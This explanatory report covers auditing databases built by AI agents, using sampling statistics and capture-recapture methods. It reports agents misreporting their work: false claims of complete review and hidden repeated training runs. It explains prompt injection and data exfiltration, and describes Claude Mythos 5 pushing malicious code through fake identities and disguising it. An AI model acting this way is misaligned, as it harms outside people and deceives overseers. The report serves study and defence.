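Finding the right page can be harder than reading it. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots with web search from 9 to 22 February 2026. Each day they took new articles from the BBC's US and Canada service and its Arabic, French, Hindi, Russian and Turkish services. A model turned the articles into 2,100 multiple-choice questions about details such as a figure, a place or a quotation.

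Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% of the questions correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. Gemini 3 Flash had also written the questions, so its narrow lead means little. The multiple-choice format helped all the chatbots. In a later one-day test, their average accuracy fell from 87% to about 70% when they had to answer without a list of options, as an agent filling a cell must.

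Three language models sorted the 1,497 errors by cause, with a majority vote deciding most cases:

| Cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Found no relevant or sufficient content | 38.8% |
| Found a related source with different details | 32.7% |
| Gave a malformed answer | 9.2% |
| Overrode the evidence it had found | 8.2% |
| Attached a fact to the wrong person, place or organisation | 4.5% |
| Misread the correct source | 3.3% |
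| Confused dates or used old information | 1.8% |
| Dropped a qualifier such as "proposed" | 1.5% |

Retrieval caused 71.5% of the errors, and misreading in the narrow sense caused 3.3%. A database checker would probably also count wrong entities, dates and qualifiers as misreadings, which would raise the misreading share to about 11%. All three models agreed on only 54.5% of the errors, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

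Accuracy was 79% in Hindi and between 89% and 91% in the other languages. The chatbots often answered Hindi questions from English sources that covered the same subject but gave different details. One BBC Hindi article put Indian sailors at 7% of the world's merchant seafarers, while English maritime sources said 10% to 12%. A chatbot that answered from those sources was wrong by the test's standard, although it had read them correctly.

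In a database, this would be a conflict between sources, and both figures might be right under different definitions. An agent that finds only the English figure can't flag the conflict. The value it records will also pass a citation audit, because the cited page contains the number.

The test doesn't show how often agents wrongly report a value as absent. The chatbots chose from five options, so a failed search usually led to a wrong choice. An agent filling a table might write "not found" instead. The large share of failed searches suggests that such entries could be common, but someone would have to repeat the search for a sample of them to find out.

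Models did much worse when the question itself contained a mistake. When Suzgun and colleagues slightly altered a fact in the question, scores fell from between 88% and 96% to between 19% and 70%. The most vulnerable model accepted the false premise 64% of the time. A column heading can also contain a false premise. If the travel writer asks for the year the Old Tower reopened, the agent may supply one even though the tower has been dark since 1988.

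### Whether agents describe their own work accurately

A user who doesn't check the sources may rely on the agent's final message, in which the agent might say it checked all 300 firms. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether such statements are true. They gave twelve models five file-review jobs, such as auditing a billing service or checking mathematical proofs. The files fitted within every model's context window. They used the agents' logs to determine which files each agent had read, counting a file as read if even one line unique to it had appeared in the agent's context.

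In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. Of those incomplete runs, 52.8% ended with an explicit false claim of a complete review and another 27.5% with a report that didn't mention the unread files. Claude Opus 5's reports were misleading in 59% of its incomplete runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 95%.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had read something from every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, but at least the user knew that the review was incomplete.

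Agents required to use helpers covered more files, but their reports were no more honest. When a review with helpers was still incomplete, the agents hid the gap in their reports in 83% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. This is worrying for the team systems that do best on large tables, because the lead agent may report that a helper finished a group of rows when the helper didn't.

Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the 67.9% isn't a general failure rate. The jobs also involved files, not web searches. The problem might be worse on the web, where there is no fixed list of pages for checking a claim to have searched thoroughly.

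False reports are also common in ordinary use. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared a sample of 435 coding agents' reports to developers with the records of the work. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected, the most common fault was overstating how complete the work was, at 32%.

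One of those claims could easily have been about a database. An agent raised a limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user that searching again would show all the serious findings. But the web page still requested only 100 results, so the user would have seen the same incomplete list.

Some false claims come from misleading tool output. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) tested agents with tool output worded either misleadingly or clearly. If a search returned 20 records, an agent could correctly say that the search returned 20, but not that the archive held only 20. Clear wording cut errors about completeness from 62% of answers to none, so developers can prevent some false claims by making the search tool show how many results it left out. Clear wording hardly reduced errors about provenance. Agents still misreported where information came from in 94% of the relevant answers,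 for example by presenting a document's identifier as the identifier of a scan.

A report can also mislead without stating anything false. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an Epoch AI experiment in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each tried to invent a better way of training a model. Fable's method brought no improvement, and Sol's achieved 15% of the gain from a method that people had published. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by chance more likely. Fable wrote in its working notes that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

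This was a single research problem without internet access, so it can't show how often agents misreport a database. But an agent could do the same thing with a database, for example by repeating a spot check until it drew a sample without errors, then reporting only that sample.

The logs are a better account of the agent's work than its final message. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a description of the usual kinds of false claim and had it compare reports with the records of the work. It caught 87% of the claims that the researchers had marked as unfaithful, and it was right about 91% of the claims it flagged. When they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60%. For a database, a short program could do part of this checking by listing every cell whose cited page the agent never fetched.

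### What a citation audit misses

Suppose the agent leaves Gull Bank out of the Marrow table and fills in the other three rows correctly. Every cited source supports the recorded value, so the table scores 100% on a citation audit, even though one of the island's four lighthouses is missing. The same thing happened on a larger scale in the election study, where the agent's figures were accurate but it left out whole races.

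Audits can also skip cells that are in the database. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) distinguishes the share of linked claims that are supported from the share of all claims that are supported. If an agent fills 100 cells and gives links for 60, and 54 of those links support the recorded value, the first measure is 90% and the second is 54%. An audit that reports only the first rewards an agent for leaving out links when it is unsure. Both measures may miss cells marked "not found", since these have no link and make no claim about the lighthouse.

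To find missing rows, a reviewer has to start from a source outside the table, for example by picking lights from the coastguard's register and looking for them among the agent's rows. With a second, independent list, a reviewer can sometimes estimate how many entries both lists missed.

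## Statistics for checking a database an agent has built

A table of four lighthouses is small enough to check completely. If the travel writer asks for every lighthouse on a long coast, the agent may return 250 rows with eight facts each, and nobody will want to check 2,000 cells against their sources. The writer can instead estimate how many cells are wrong by checking a random sample, and how many rows are missing by running a second search.

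### How many cells are wrong

Suppose a reviewer checks 200 of the 2,000 cells at random and finds 6 errors. The best estimate of the error rate is 6/200, or 3%, which would mean 60 wrong cells in the table. Another 200 cells would probably have contained a different number of errors, so the reviewer also needs a range. The reviewer can calculate a 95% confidence interval, using a method whose ranges contain the true rate in about 95% of samples.

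The Wilson interval works well when there are few errors. If p is the share of sampled cells that are wrong, n is the number checked, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For 6 errors in 200 cells, the interval runs from 1.4% to 6.4%, so the table could easily have as few as 28 wrong cells or as many as 128. Checking more cells narrows the range, but slowly:

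| Cells checked | Errors found | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 3% | 1.0% to 8.5% |
| 200 | 6 | 3% | 1.4% to 6.4% |
| 800 | 24 | 3% | 2.0% to 4.4% |

A random sample of 200 cells would give almost the same interval for a table of 200,000 cells as for a smaller one, so a large database takes little more work to audit than a small one.

A table can contain errors even if a sample of its cells has none. If 1% of the cells were wrong, a reviewer who checked 300 of them would find no errors 4.9% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. Finding no errors in 300 cells is therefore consistent with an error rate of about 1%, or 20 wrong cells in this table. As a rule of thumb, finding no errors in n cells is consistent with an error rate of about 3/n.

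A reviewer also cannot establish from a sample that every cell is right. If only one of the table's 2,000 cells were wrong, the reviewer would need to check 1,900 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it.

The sample has to include cells marked "not found", even though checking one takes a new search. The reviewer should draw the sample with a script that the agent doesn't control. If the agent then repairs the table, the reviewer needs a new sample, because the old one no longer represents the table.

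### Sampling where errors cluster

A random sample gives a fair estimate of the average error rate however the errors are spread, but a low average can hide a column with many errors. Jeong reran three systems and scored each type of column separately. They got 58% of dates right but only 49% of free-text cells. Accuracy also varies with the source and the language. As described earlier, agents did better when one page held the whole table, and chatbots did worse on news in Hindi.

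The sample may also miss a small group of cells entirely. If 20 of the 2,000 cells come from pages in a minority language, there is a 12% chance that a random sample of 200 will include none of them.

A reviewer should divide the table into groups and sample each one separately, which statisticians call stratified sampling. It makes sense to group by column, language and type of source. If several agents shared the work, the reviewer should also sample each agent's rows, because one of them may have done badly. Sampling early and late rows separately could show whether the agent became careless or ran out of searches.

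Suppose 1,600 of the cells come from an official register and 400 from local websites. The reviewer checks 100 of each and finds 1 error among the register cells and 12 among the others. Simply pooling the samples would give 13/200, or 6.5%, which is too high because the sample has far more than its share of local websites. Weighting each group by its size gives

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 12% = 3.2%.

This estimate is close to the 3% in the first example, but much more useful because it shows where most of the errors are. About 48 of the estimated 64 are in the 400 cells from local websites, so the reviewer could have all of those cells checked and leave the register cells alone.

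Reviewers may prefer to check whole rows, because the facts about one lighthouse are often on the same page. This saves time but gives less information per cell. If m is the number of cells in each row and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same row, n sampled cells are worth only about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

cells drawn separately. With 25 rows of eight cells and a correlation of 0.3, the 200 cells are worth about 65. Six errors would then give an interval of roughly 0.8% to 10.5%.

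### How many rows are missing

Sampling cells can't reveal missing rows, but a second search can help. Suppose one agent finds 180 lighthouses and another, which hasn't seen the first list, finds 170, with 153 on both lists. The second agent found 153 of the first agent's 180, or 85%. If it found 85% of all the lighthouses too, its 170 are 85% of the total, which must be 200. This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate:

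N ≈ (A × B) / M = (180 × 170) / 153 = 200,

where A and B are the lengths of the two lists and M is the number of entities on both. Together the lists contain 180 + 170 − 153 = 197 different lighthouses, so both agents missed about three.

Biologists call this approach capture-recapture, because they use it to count animals by catching, marking and releasing some of them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, adapt it to literature reviews in which two people each look for every relevant paper. They recommend a slightly different estimate of the number missed:

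(A − M + 1)(B − M + 1) / M = (28 × 18) / 153 ≈ 3.3.

Their formula for the standard deviation gives 2.1, so anywhere from one to five missing lighthouses would be unsurprising. In a real medical review, one author found 177 papers and the other 265, with 171 in common. Together they found 271, and the method suggests they missed about four.

The estimate becomes almost useless when the lists barely overlap. For two lists of 323 and 101 entries with three in common, Webster and Kemp estimate a total of about 11,000, with a standard deviation of about 7,600.

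Even a large overlap is reassuring only under strong assumptions. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), a study of deaths in Gaza, lists four for the basic method. The population must not change between searches, every member must be equally easy to find, the searches must be independent, and the lists must be matched without mistakes.

Matching mistakes usually make the estimate too high. If the reviewer fails to recognise five lighthouses because the lists use different names for them, the overlap falls to 148 and the estimated total rises to 207. Entries that don't belong also raise the estimate. If nine of the first agent's 180 lighthouses are really harbour lamps that the second agent rightly left out, removing them lowers the estimate from 200 to 190. The reviewer should therefore clean up both lists before comparing them.

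Shared blind spots make the estimate too low, which is more dangerous because the table then looks nearly complete. Suppose there are 250 lighthouses, but both agents use a search engine that has indexed pages about only 200 of them. The first agent finds 90% of those 200 and the second independently finds 85%. They will typically return lists of 180 and 170 with 153 in common, as before. The estimate is again 200, but the combined list is missing 53 lighthouses instead of three.

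Sharing a model can have the same effect, because two copies may try the same searches and stop at the same point. Even two good searches can both miss obscure entities. Webster and Kemp warn that the method fails worst when one group is much harder to find than the rest.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used the method on logs that had each lost some records to estimate how many actions AI agents had taken, then compared the results with the true count. With two activity logs and a record of the changes the agents had made, the 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs. If the 23 other runs, which he excluded because of problems with the data, count as failures, the success rate is 90%.

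With the two activity logs alone, the interval contained the true count in only 10 of the 277 runs. Theodoro had deliberately shut down both logs' forwarding programs at the same time, so the logs tended to lose the same actions. In a simulation, he made the logs a fifth more likely to lose the actions that the record of changes couldn't show either. Only 19% of the intervals then contained the true count, yet they were barely wider than before, so a user would have had no warning. Inexact matching also reduced the share of intervals containing the true count, from 95% to 40% in one setting.

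These experiments concern logs, but the lesson probably applies to web searches too. The second list should come from a different kind of source, such as a licensing register, a trade directory or a search in the local language. With two lists from the same search engine, one can at best estimate how much that engine could have found.

Running more searches allows another estimate of the total number of entities, based on how many turn up only once. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) gives the Good-Turing formula, D / (1 − f/n), where D is the number of entities in the table, n is the number of sightings and f is the number of entities seen exactly once. If several searches produce 600 sightings of 197 lighthouses, 12 of which appear only once, the estimated total is 197/0.98, or about 201. In tests on Wikidata, a large public database, estimators of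 this kind converged on the right number for five of eight classes of entity. They can't detect entities that no search can reach either.

### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

Since checking by hand is slow, it is tempting to have a second model check the table and accept every cell on which the two agree. This would work well if models made unrelated mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for what happens when they don't. Suppose two models examine the wrong cells in a table, and the first accepts a share p₁ of them and the second a share p₂. If ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, the share that both accept is

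p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If the first model accepts 10% of the wrong cells and the second accepts 5%, the result depends heavily on ρ. The last column is the share of the better model's mistakes that the other would catch:

| Correlation between mistakes | Wrong cells that both accept | Better model's mistakes that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 1.8% | 64% |
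| 0.4 | 3.1% | 38% |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 5.0% | 0% |

Models' errors can be correlated enough that adding more judges helps little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the same formula that reduced 200 cells to 65, nine such judges are worth only 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

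Models' forecasting errors seem to be even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, although that range comes from an earlier study.

Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a figure of 87% for questions about Colombian law. For 98.4% of those questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best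 single model's 90.5%.

Adding more models may help less than the correlations suggest. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 maths problems. All 67 failed the same 17 problems (5.2%). A statistical model based on the correlation between every pair of models predicted that they would all fail on only 2.3%. A few of the 17 may have had faulty reference answers, which would make every model look wrong, but shared failures were also common on programming tasks.

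There is poor evidence that using models from different companies helps, although it is often suggested as a remedy. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models (which anyone can download), reading each model's verdicts on claims from its internal activity. With one reading method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

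Asking one model the same question repeatedly is no better as a check. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected 50 answers per question from several models. On difficult science questions where GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, that answer was wrong in 48% of cases.

The newest models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4.1 and many of the other older models in these studies, but their remaining mistakes may not be independent. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

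Agreement between two agents is probably better evidence in a database than on a multiple-choice test, because they are unlikely to invent the same tower height by accident. If both report that the tower at Skell Point is 34 metres tall, they have probably both seen that number somewhere. But if both read the tourist board's page, they will both repeat its error. A second source would be more useful here than a second model, because the coastguard lists the height as 22 metres, which would reveal the conflict.

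Comparing two agents' tables is still a good way to find errors. If the tables disagree on 100 of the 2,000 cells, a person can check all 100. The person can then check a random 200 of the other 1,900 to estimate how many errors the comparison missed because both agents entered the same wrong value.

Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that needs no known answers. The reviewer asks each model, in separate conversations, whether a tower is taller than 30 metres and whether it is 30 metres or shorter. A model that says yes to both has made a mistake. If both models do so for the same tower, they share an error. The check only catches contradictions, so it misses shared errors when each model's two answers are consistent but wrong.

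### Ko-WideSearch's three checks

Jeong had a similar problem with Ko-WideSearch's reference tables, because he couldn't check 14,560 cells by hand. Agents running GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash built the tables from live web searches, and each table then had to pass three automatic checks.

The closed-book test gives a model the question without web access and rejects the table if the model can recall at least half of the cells or if the result is inconclusive. This keeps the benchmark from rewarding memory, but an ordinary user has no reason to reject a table because a model already knows the facts. The test could still help a reviewer see which columns an agent might have filled without opening a web page.

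Independent re-enumeration tests the list of rows. A second agent, running a model from a different family, gets only the question and makes its own list. The two lists must have a membership F1 of at least 0.7. The lists of 180 and 170 lighthouses share 153, so they would pass with a score of 2 × 153 / (180 + 170) = 0.87. The threshold is lenient, since two lists of 20 entries pass even if they share only 14.

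The second lookup checks the value in each cell. A fact-checking agent gets the entities' names and looks up every attribute again, and it is told not to trust any value it is given. If fewer than 60% of a column's values match, the pipeline drops the column and rewrites the question without it. At least one column has to remain. The 60% threshold is also lenient, since a column of 20 values passes with eight disagreements.

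Before comparing values, a program removes differences in format. Jeong found that a simpler comparison rejected good columns because one agent had written "12,742 km" and the other "12742". The program also accepts numbers that differ by up to 5%. This makes sense for populations that change every month, but it would also accept a tower's height recorded as 23 metres instead of 22.

The design has two strengths that are easy to copy. The second agent starts from the question, so it can find rows the first agent missed, and the fact-checker looks for the values itself instead of judging whether the first agent's sources seem convincing. The design goes further than the verification pass that Afonso and colleagues queued but did not run, which would only have had an agent reread the cited sources. However, both of Jeong's agents relied on Korean web search and could have missed the same pages.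 A native speaker reviewed a sample of the finished tables, but the paper gives no error rate for them.

Someone building a real database should keep the disagreements and have a person review them. A benchmark's author can drop a difficult column, but the travel writer still needs to know whether visitors may climb the towers. A random audit of the finished table would then help estimate how many errors remain.

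### Correcting an average

Researchers often want an average or a trend from a database more than any particular cell. In that case, they can use a hand-checked sample to correct the estimate without correcting every row.

Suppose an agent records whether each of 2,200 towns has banned short holiday lets, and human coders check a random 200. In that sample, the agent records a ban in 82 towns (41%) and the human coders in 72 (36%), so the agent's figure is 5 points too high. The agent records a ban in 40% of the other 2,000 towns, and subtracting 5 points gives a corrected figure of 35%.

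Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this idea into a general method, which also works for medians and regressions. For an average, it is what survey statisticians call the difference estimator. If f is the agent's code for a unit (1 for a ban, 0 for none) and Y is the human coders' answer, the corrected estimate is

(average of f over the N unchecked units) − (average of f − Y over the n checked units).

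Its variance is approximately

σ²(f − Y)/n + σ²(f)/N,

where σ² is the variance of the quantity in brackets. The first term reflects uncertainty about the agent's errors, and the second reflects uncertainty from having a limited number of towns. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

Suppose the agent wrongly recorded a ban in 14 of the 200 checked towns and missed one in 4. The difference f − Y is then 1 for 14 towns, −1 for 4 and 0 for the rest. Its average is 10/200 = 0.05, and its variance is 18/200 − 0.05² = 0.0875. The variance of f among the other towns is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The variance of the estimate is therefore

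0.0875/200 + 0.24/2,000 ≈ 0.00056,

and the interval is 35% plus or minus 4.6 points.

| Data used | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's codes for 2,000 towns | 40% | 37.9% to 42.1% |
| Human codes for 200 towns | 36% | 29.3% to 42.7% |
| Both, with the correction | 35% | 30.4% to 39.6% |

The agent's codes alone give the narrowest interval, but that interval reflects only chance variation between towns, not the agent's mistakes. Human coders would have to check 413 towns to get an interval about as narrow as the corrected one, so in this example the agent's data roughly halve the hand coding needed.

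Correcting errors only in the checked towns barely helps. It would lower the overall figure only to 39.6%, because the 2,000 unchecked towns would still have the same bias. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) likewise warns that mixing human and machine labels this way can leave an estimate biased.

If the agent is very inaccurate, subtracting its average error can make the estimate noisier than the human codes alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies the agent's codes by a weight λ in both parts of the formula. A weight of 1 gives the basic method, and a weight of 0 ignores the agent. Any weight fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, and the best weight makes its variance no larger than that of the human codes alone. Researchers can use the software that accompanies *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026)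 to work out beforehand how many units to check.

The basic method works even if the agent is inaccurate, as long as the checked towns are a random sample of the same population and the human codes are right. The researchers also mustn't use the sample to improve the agent first. If they rewrite the codebook after seeing the agent's 18 errors and run the agent again, it will probably do better on those 200 towns than on the rest, and the correction will be too small. They would need a new sample to measure the new version's errors.

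### Correcting a regression

An agent's errors can also create a false pattern in the data. Suppose small towns tend to publish their rules as scanned images, which the agent often fails to read. Its table may then make large towns look more likely to ban holiday lets, even if they aren't. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, 2023) simulated a regression on labels that were 90% accurate, and only 40% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value.

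Their solution, design-based supervised learning, replaces each label with an adjusted value:

Ỹ = g + (R/π)(Y − g).

Here g is a prediction of the right answer, based on the agent's code and other facts about the town. R is 1 if a person checked the town and 0 otherwise, Y is that person's answer, and π is the probability, set in advance, that a person checks the town. To avoid testing predictions on the data used to make them, researchers divide the towns into groups and predict each group's answers from the hand-checked towns in the other groups.

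The adjusted value for an unchecked town is the prediction, g. For a checked town, the method adds the prediction's error (the person's code minus g), multiplied by 1/π to account for similar towns that nobody checked. Suppose a town has a one in ten chance of being checked, the prediction is 1 and the person finds no ban. The adjusted value is 1 + 10 × (0 − 1) = −9. This value is meaningless for a single town and should never appear in the published table, but the adjusted values average out correctly over many towns. The researchers then use them in the regression in place of the agent's codes.

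The crucial requirement is that every unit has a known, nonzero chance of being checked. The chances can differ, so the reviewer can check 30% of the towns with scanned rules and 5% of the others. The reviewer can therefore use the same stratified sample to audit the table and correct the regression. But if the reviewer checks only towns with rules in English, the method can't correct errors in the rest.

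Very small samples are risky. *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* (2023) reports that with 25 hand-labelled items, the method's intervals contained the true value more than 86% of the time on each of the 17 tasks tested. That is impressive for so little labelling, but it may still fall short of the intended 95%.

Human checkers also make mistakes, and a correction based on wrong answers introduces its own bias. In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) have ordinary coders label the sample and experts decide the correct labels for a random part of it. The experts' decisions are used to correct the coders' labels, which are then used to correct the machine's. The experts can review more of the cases where the coders disagree, but they must also review some where the coders agree. In experiments where the coders'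 labels contained useful information, this method reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using the experts' decisions alone.

None of these corrections can make up for missing rows. If the agent found only 197 of 250 towns, and 35% of those have a ban, the share among all 250 could be from 28% to 49%, depending on how many of the 53 missed towns have one.

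## What happens when pages mislead agents or agents exceed their task

An agent that builds a database from the web may read thousands of pages by people it knows nothing about. Most of them weren't trying to influence an agent, but some have a reason to. A company may want a better entry in a market survey, and a thief may want the files on the user's computer. Agents can also cause harm without being misled, by taking steps their users never asked for in order to finish a job. Checking the database's cells against their sources catches very few of these problems.

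### How a page can mislead an agent

Suppose a hotel on Marrow describes the ornamental lamp on its roof as the island's fifth lighthouse, open daily. If the agent accepts this claim, it will add a false row to the table. The agent has followed the travel writer's request and cited a real page that supports the row, so the row would pass a citation audit. Comparing the table with the coastguard's register would reveal the error.

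The page could also contain a prompt injection, such as an instruction to recommend the hotel or open another file. This can work because the page enters the same prompt as the user's request. Developers label pages as tool results and train models not to obey instructions in them, but the model still has to work out which parts of the prompt carry the user's authority. If it gets this wrong, it may misuse any permission it has, not just its permission to write in the table. The table may look perfect afterwards, and the misuse will be visible only in the log of tool calls.

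Training a model to ignore instructions planted in web pages doesn't protect it from false claims. Even a model that ignored every such instruction could still list the hotel's lamp as a lighthouse.

### False facts among true ones

In *LEGION*, Amouyal, Glick and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents separate relevant records from misleading ones, using company logs instead of web pages. They simulated two companies, with hundreds of thousands of records of logins, emails and file use, and hid the traces of a cyberattack among them. The simulation also included innocent events that looked suspicious, such as an employee logging in from abroad. Agents of five designs each started from a single alert and had to list the internet and email addresses involved in the attack.

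The agents found 82% to 88% of these addresses, but only 61% to 72% of the addresses they listed belonged to the attack. In the original WideSearch tests, by contrast, agents missed more than they wrongly included. Data collected from sources full of lookalikes is therefore likely to have wrong rows as well as missing ones. Tripling the number of misleading events lowered one agent's precision only from 69% to 67%, so it probably had more trouble judging each record in context than handling the number of decoys.

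Nobody wrote those decoys to fool a particular agent. A page written for that purpose could be more convincing, and a language model can write hundreds of them cheaply. If an agent accepts any value that three websites support, a publisher with three websites can get it to accept a false one. The risk is probably greatest for subjects with few genuine pages to contradict the planted ones. How often this works is unknown.

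The best protection is to rank the sources before the run, as Afonso and colleagues do, so that the coastguard's information takes precedence over a hotel's. For facts that no official source covers, a reviewer should count independent origins instead of pages, because ten sites that repeat one press release are a single source. A short program can also list every row that relies on only one unfamiliar website, so that a person can check those first.

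### Instructions planted in pages

Some models resist prompt injection better than others. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. On safety tests for coding and computer use, it scored between two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview.

A record result doesn't mean that the remaining risk is small, because even a low rate of success per page adds up over a long job. If an agent meets n planted instructions and obeys each with probability q, the chance that it obeys at least one is

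1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

The agent that researched politicians for Zhu and colleagues opened roughly 5,000 to 8,000 documents. Suppose an agent reads 5,000 pages, one in a thousand contains a planted instruction, and the agent obeys 2% of these instructions. It will encounter five, and the chance that it obeys at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. If one page in a hundred contains a planted instruction, it will encounter 50, and the chance is 64%.

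These rates are invented, and the formula assumes that the attempts are independent. Fifty copies of the same text would probably all fail or all succeed against the same model. An attacker who can test different wordings beforehand could also succeed much more often than average.

Harnesses can reduce the risk. Codex's stored search index limits contact with live pages. Claude Code's main agent usually receives only an answer about a page, which makes an attack harder, though the answer may still repeat a planted instruction.

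Databases allow another defence because the schema defines what kind of value belongs in each cell. One agent can read the pages with no other permissions, and a program can reject any value that doesn't fit the schema. If the height column accepts only numbers from 0 to 100, a hostile page can make the height wrong but can't pass a command to anything that reads the table later. A free-text column such as "notes on access" could still carry a command.

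### Private data, untrusted pages and a way to send data out

For an ordinary user, the worst result of a prompt injection may be the theft of private data. For this to happen, the agent must be able to read private data, read pages that strangers can write, and have some way to send data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". If the travel writer's agent works in a folder that also holds her bank details, a page could contain instructions to send those details to a stranger.

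Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, but each has a cost:

| What the user removes | What it prevents | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | The agent has no secrets to reveal | The agent can't combine web data with private files, such as a customer list |
| Untrusted pages | Strangers have no page through which to instruct the agent | The agent can't search the open web and needs documents that someone has vetted |
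| A way to send data out | Secrets stay on the user's computer even if the agent obeys a hostile page | The agent can't open live pages freely or run most scrapers |

An agent that may open any web page can leak information even if it can't send email or fill in forms, because every request for a page sends an address to a server, and the address can contain data. Restricting the agent to approved domains helps only if an attacker can't collect data through one of them.

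For a database of public facts, private data is usually the easiest thing to remove, because an agent doesn't need it to build, say, a table of lighthouses. Willison does this by using a separate repository with nothing sensitive in it. A company that wants to match public facts to its customer list can split the job. An agent without access to the list collects the facts, and a program without internet access does the matching. This fails if the agent has to search for the customers by name, because the searches reveal who the customers are.

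None of these measures keeps false facts out of the table. An agent with no access to secrets and no way to send data out can still accept false claims from a deceptive page.

### When an agent attacked a real software project

Claude Mythos 5 had resisted planted instructions very well in Gray Swan's benchmark. A month later, it went far beyond its task in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced AI.

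UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes 122 runs with seven models. Each agent had to complete a cybersecurity challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, in a simulated network. The institute had given the agents internet access, partly so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. In 10 of the runs, the institute found 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the challenge. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

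In the most serious case, Mythos 5 failed to solve the challenge by permitted means, then proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project and used invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone objected in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human reviewer caught the malicious code and rejected it. The institute found no evidence of real harm, but admits that in several cases the agents nearly succeeded, and failed because people happened to be careful.

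Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%. That figure is specific to a very hard test that was sometimes faulty. In some runs, the instructions prohibited access to the network needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden network in seven of its ten runs with such instructions. But the faults can't fully explain its conduct, because in some runs it overstepped despite having what it needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it assumed that models with safety training wouldn't need that instruction.

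Agents also acted on text that other agents had left on the public web. One agent posted messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts and files. Later agents found and used these messages. Because the messages helped them with their own task, this was a smaller departure from it than obeying a hostile page would have been, but nobody had given the agent that posted them any authority over the later agents. When two agents share notes this way, their searches for missing rows are also no longer independent.

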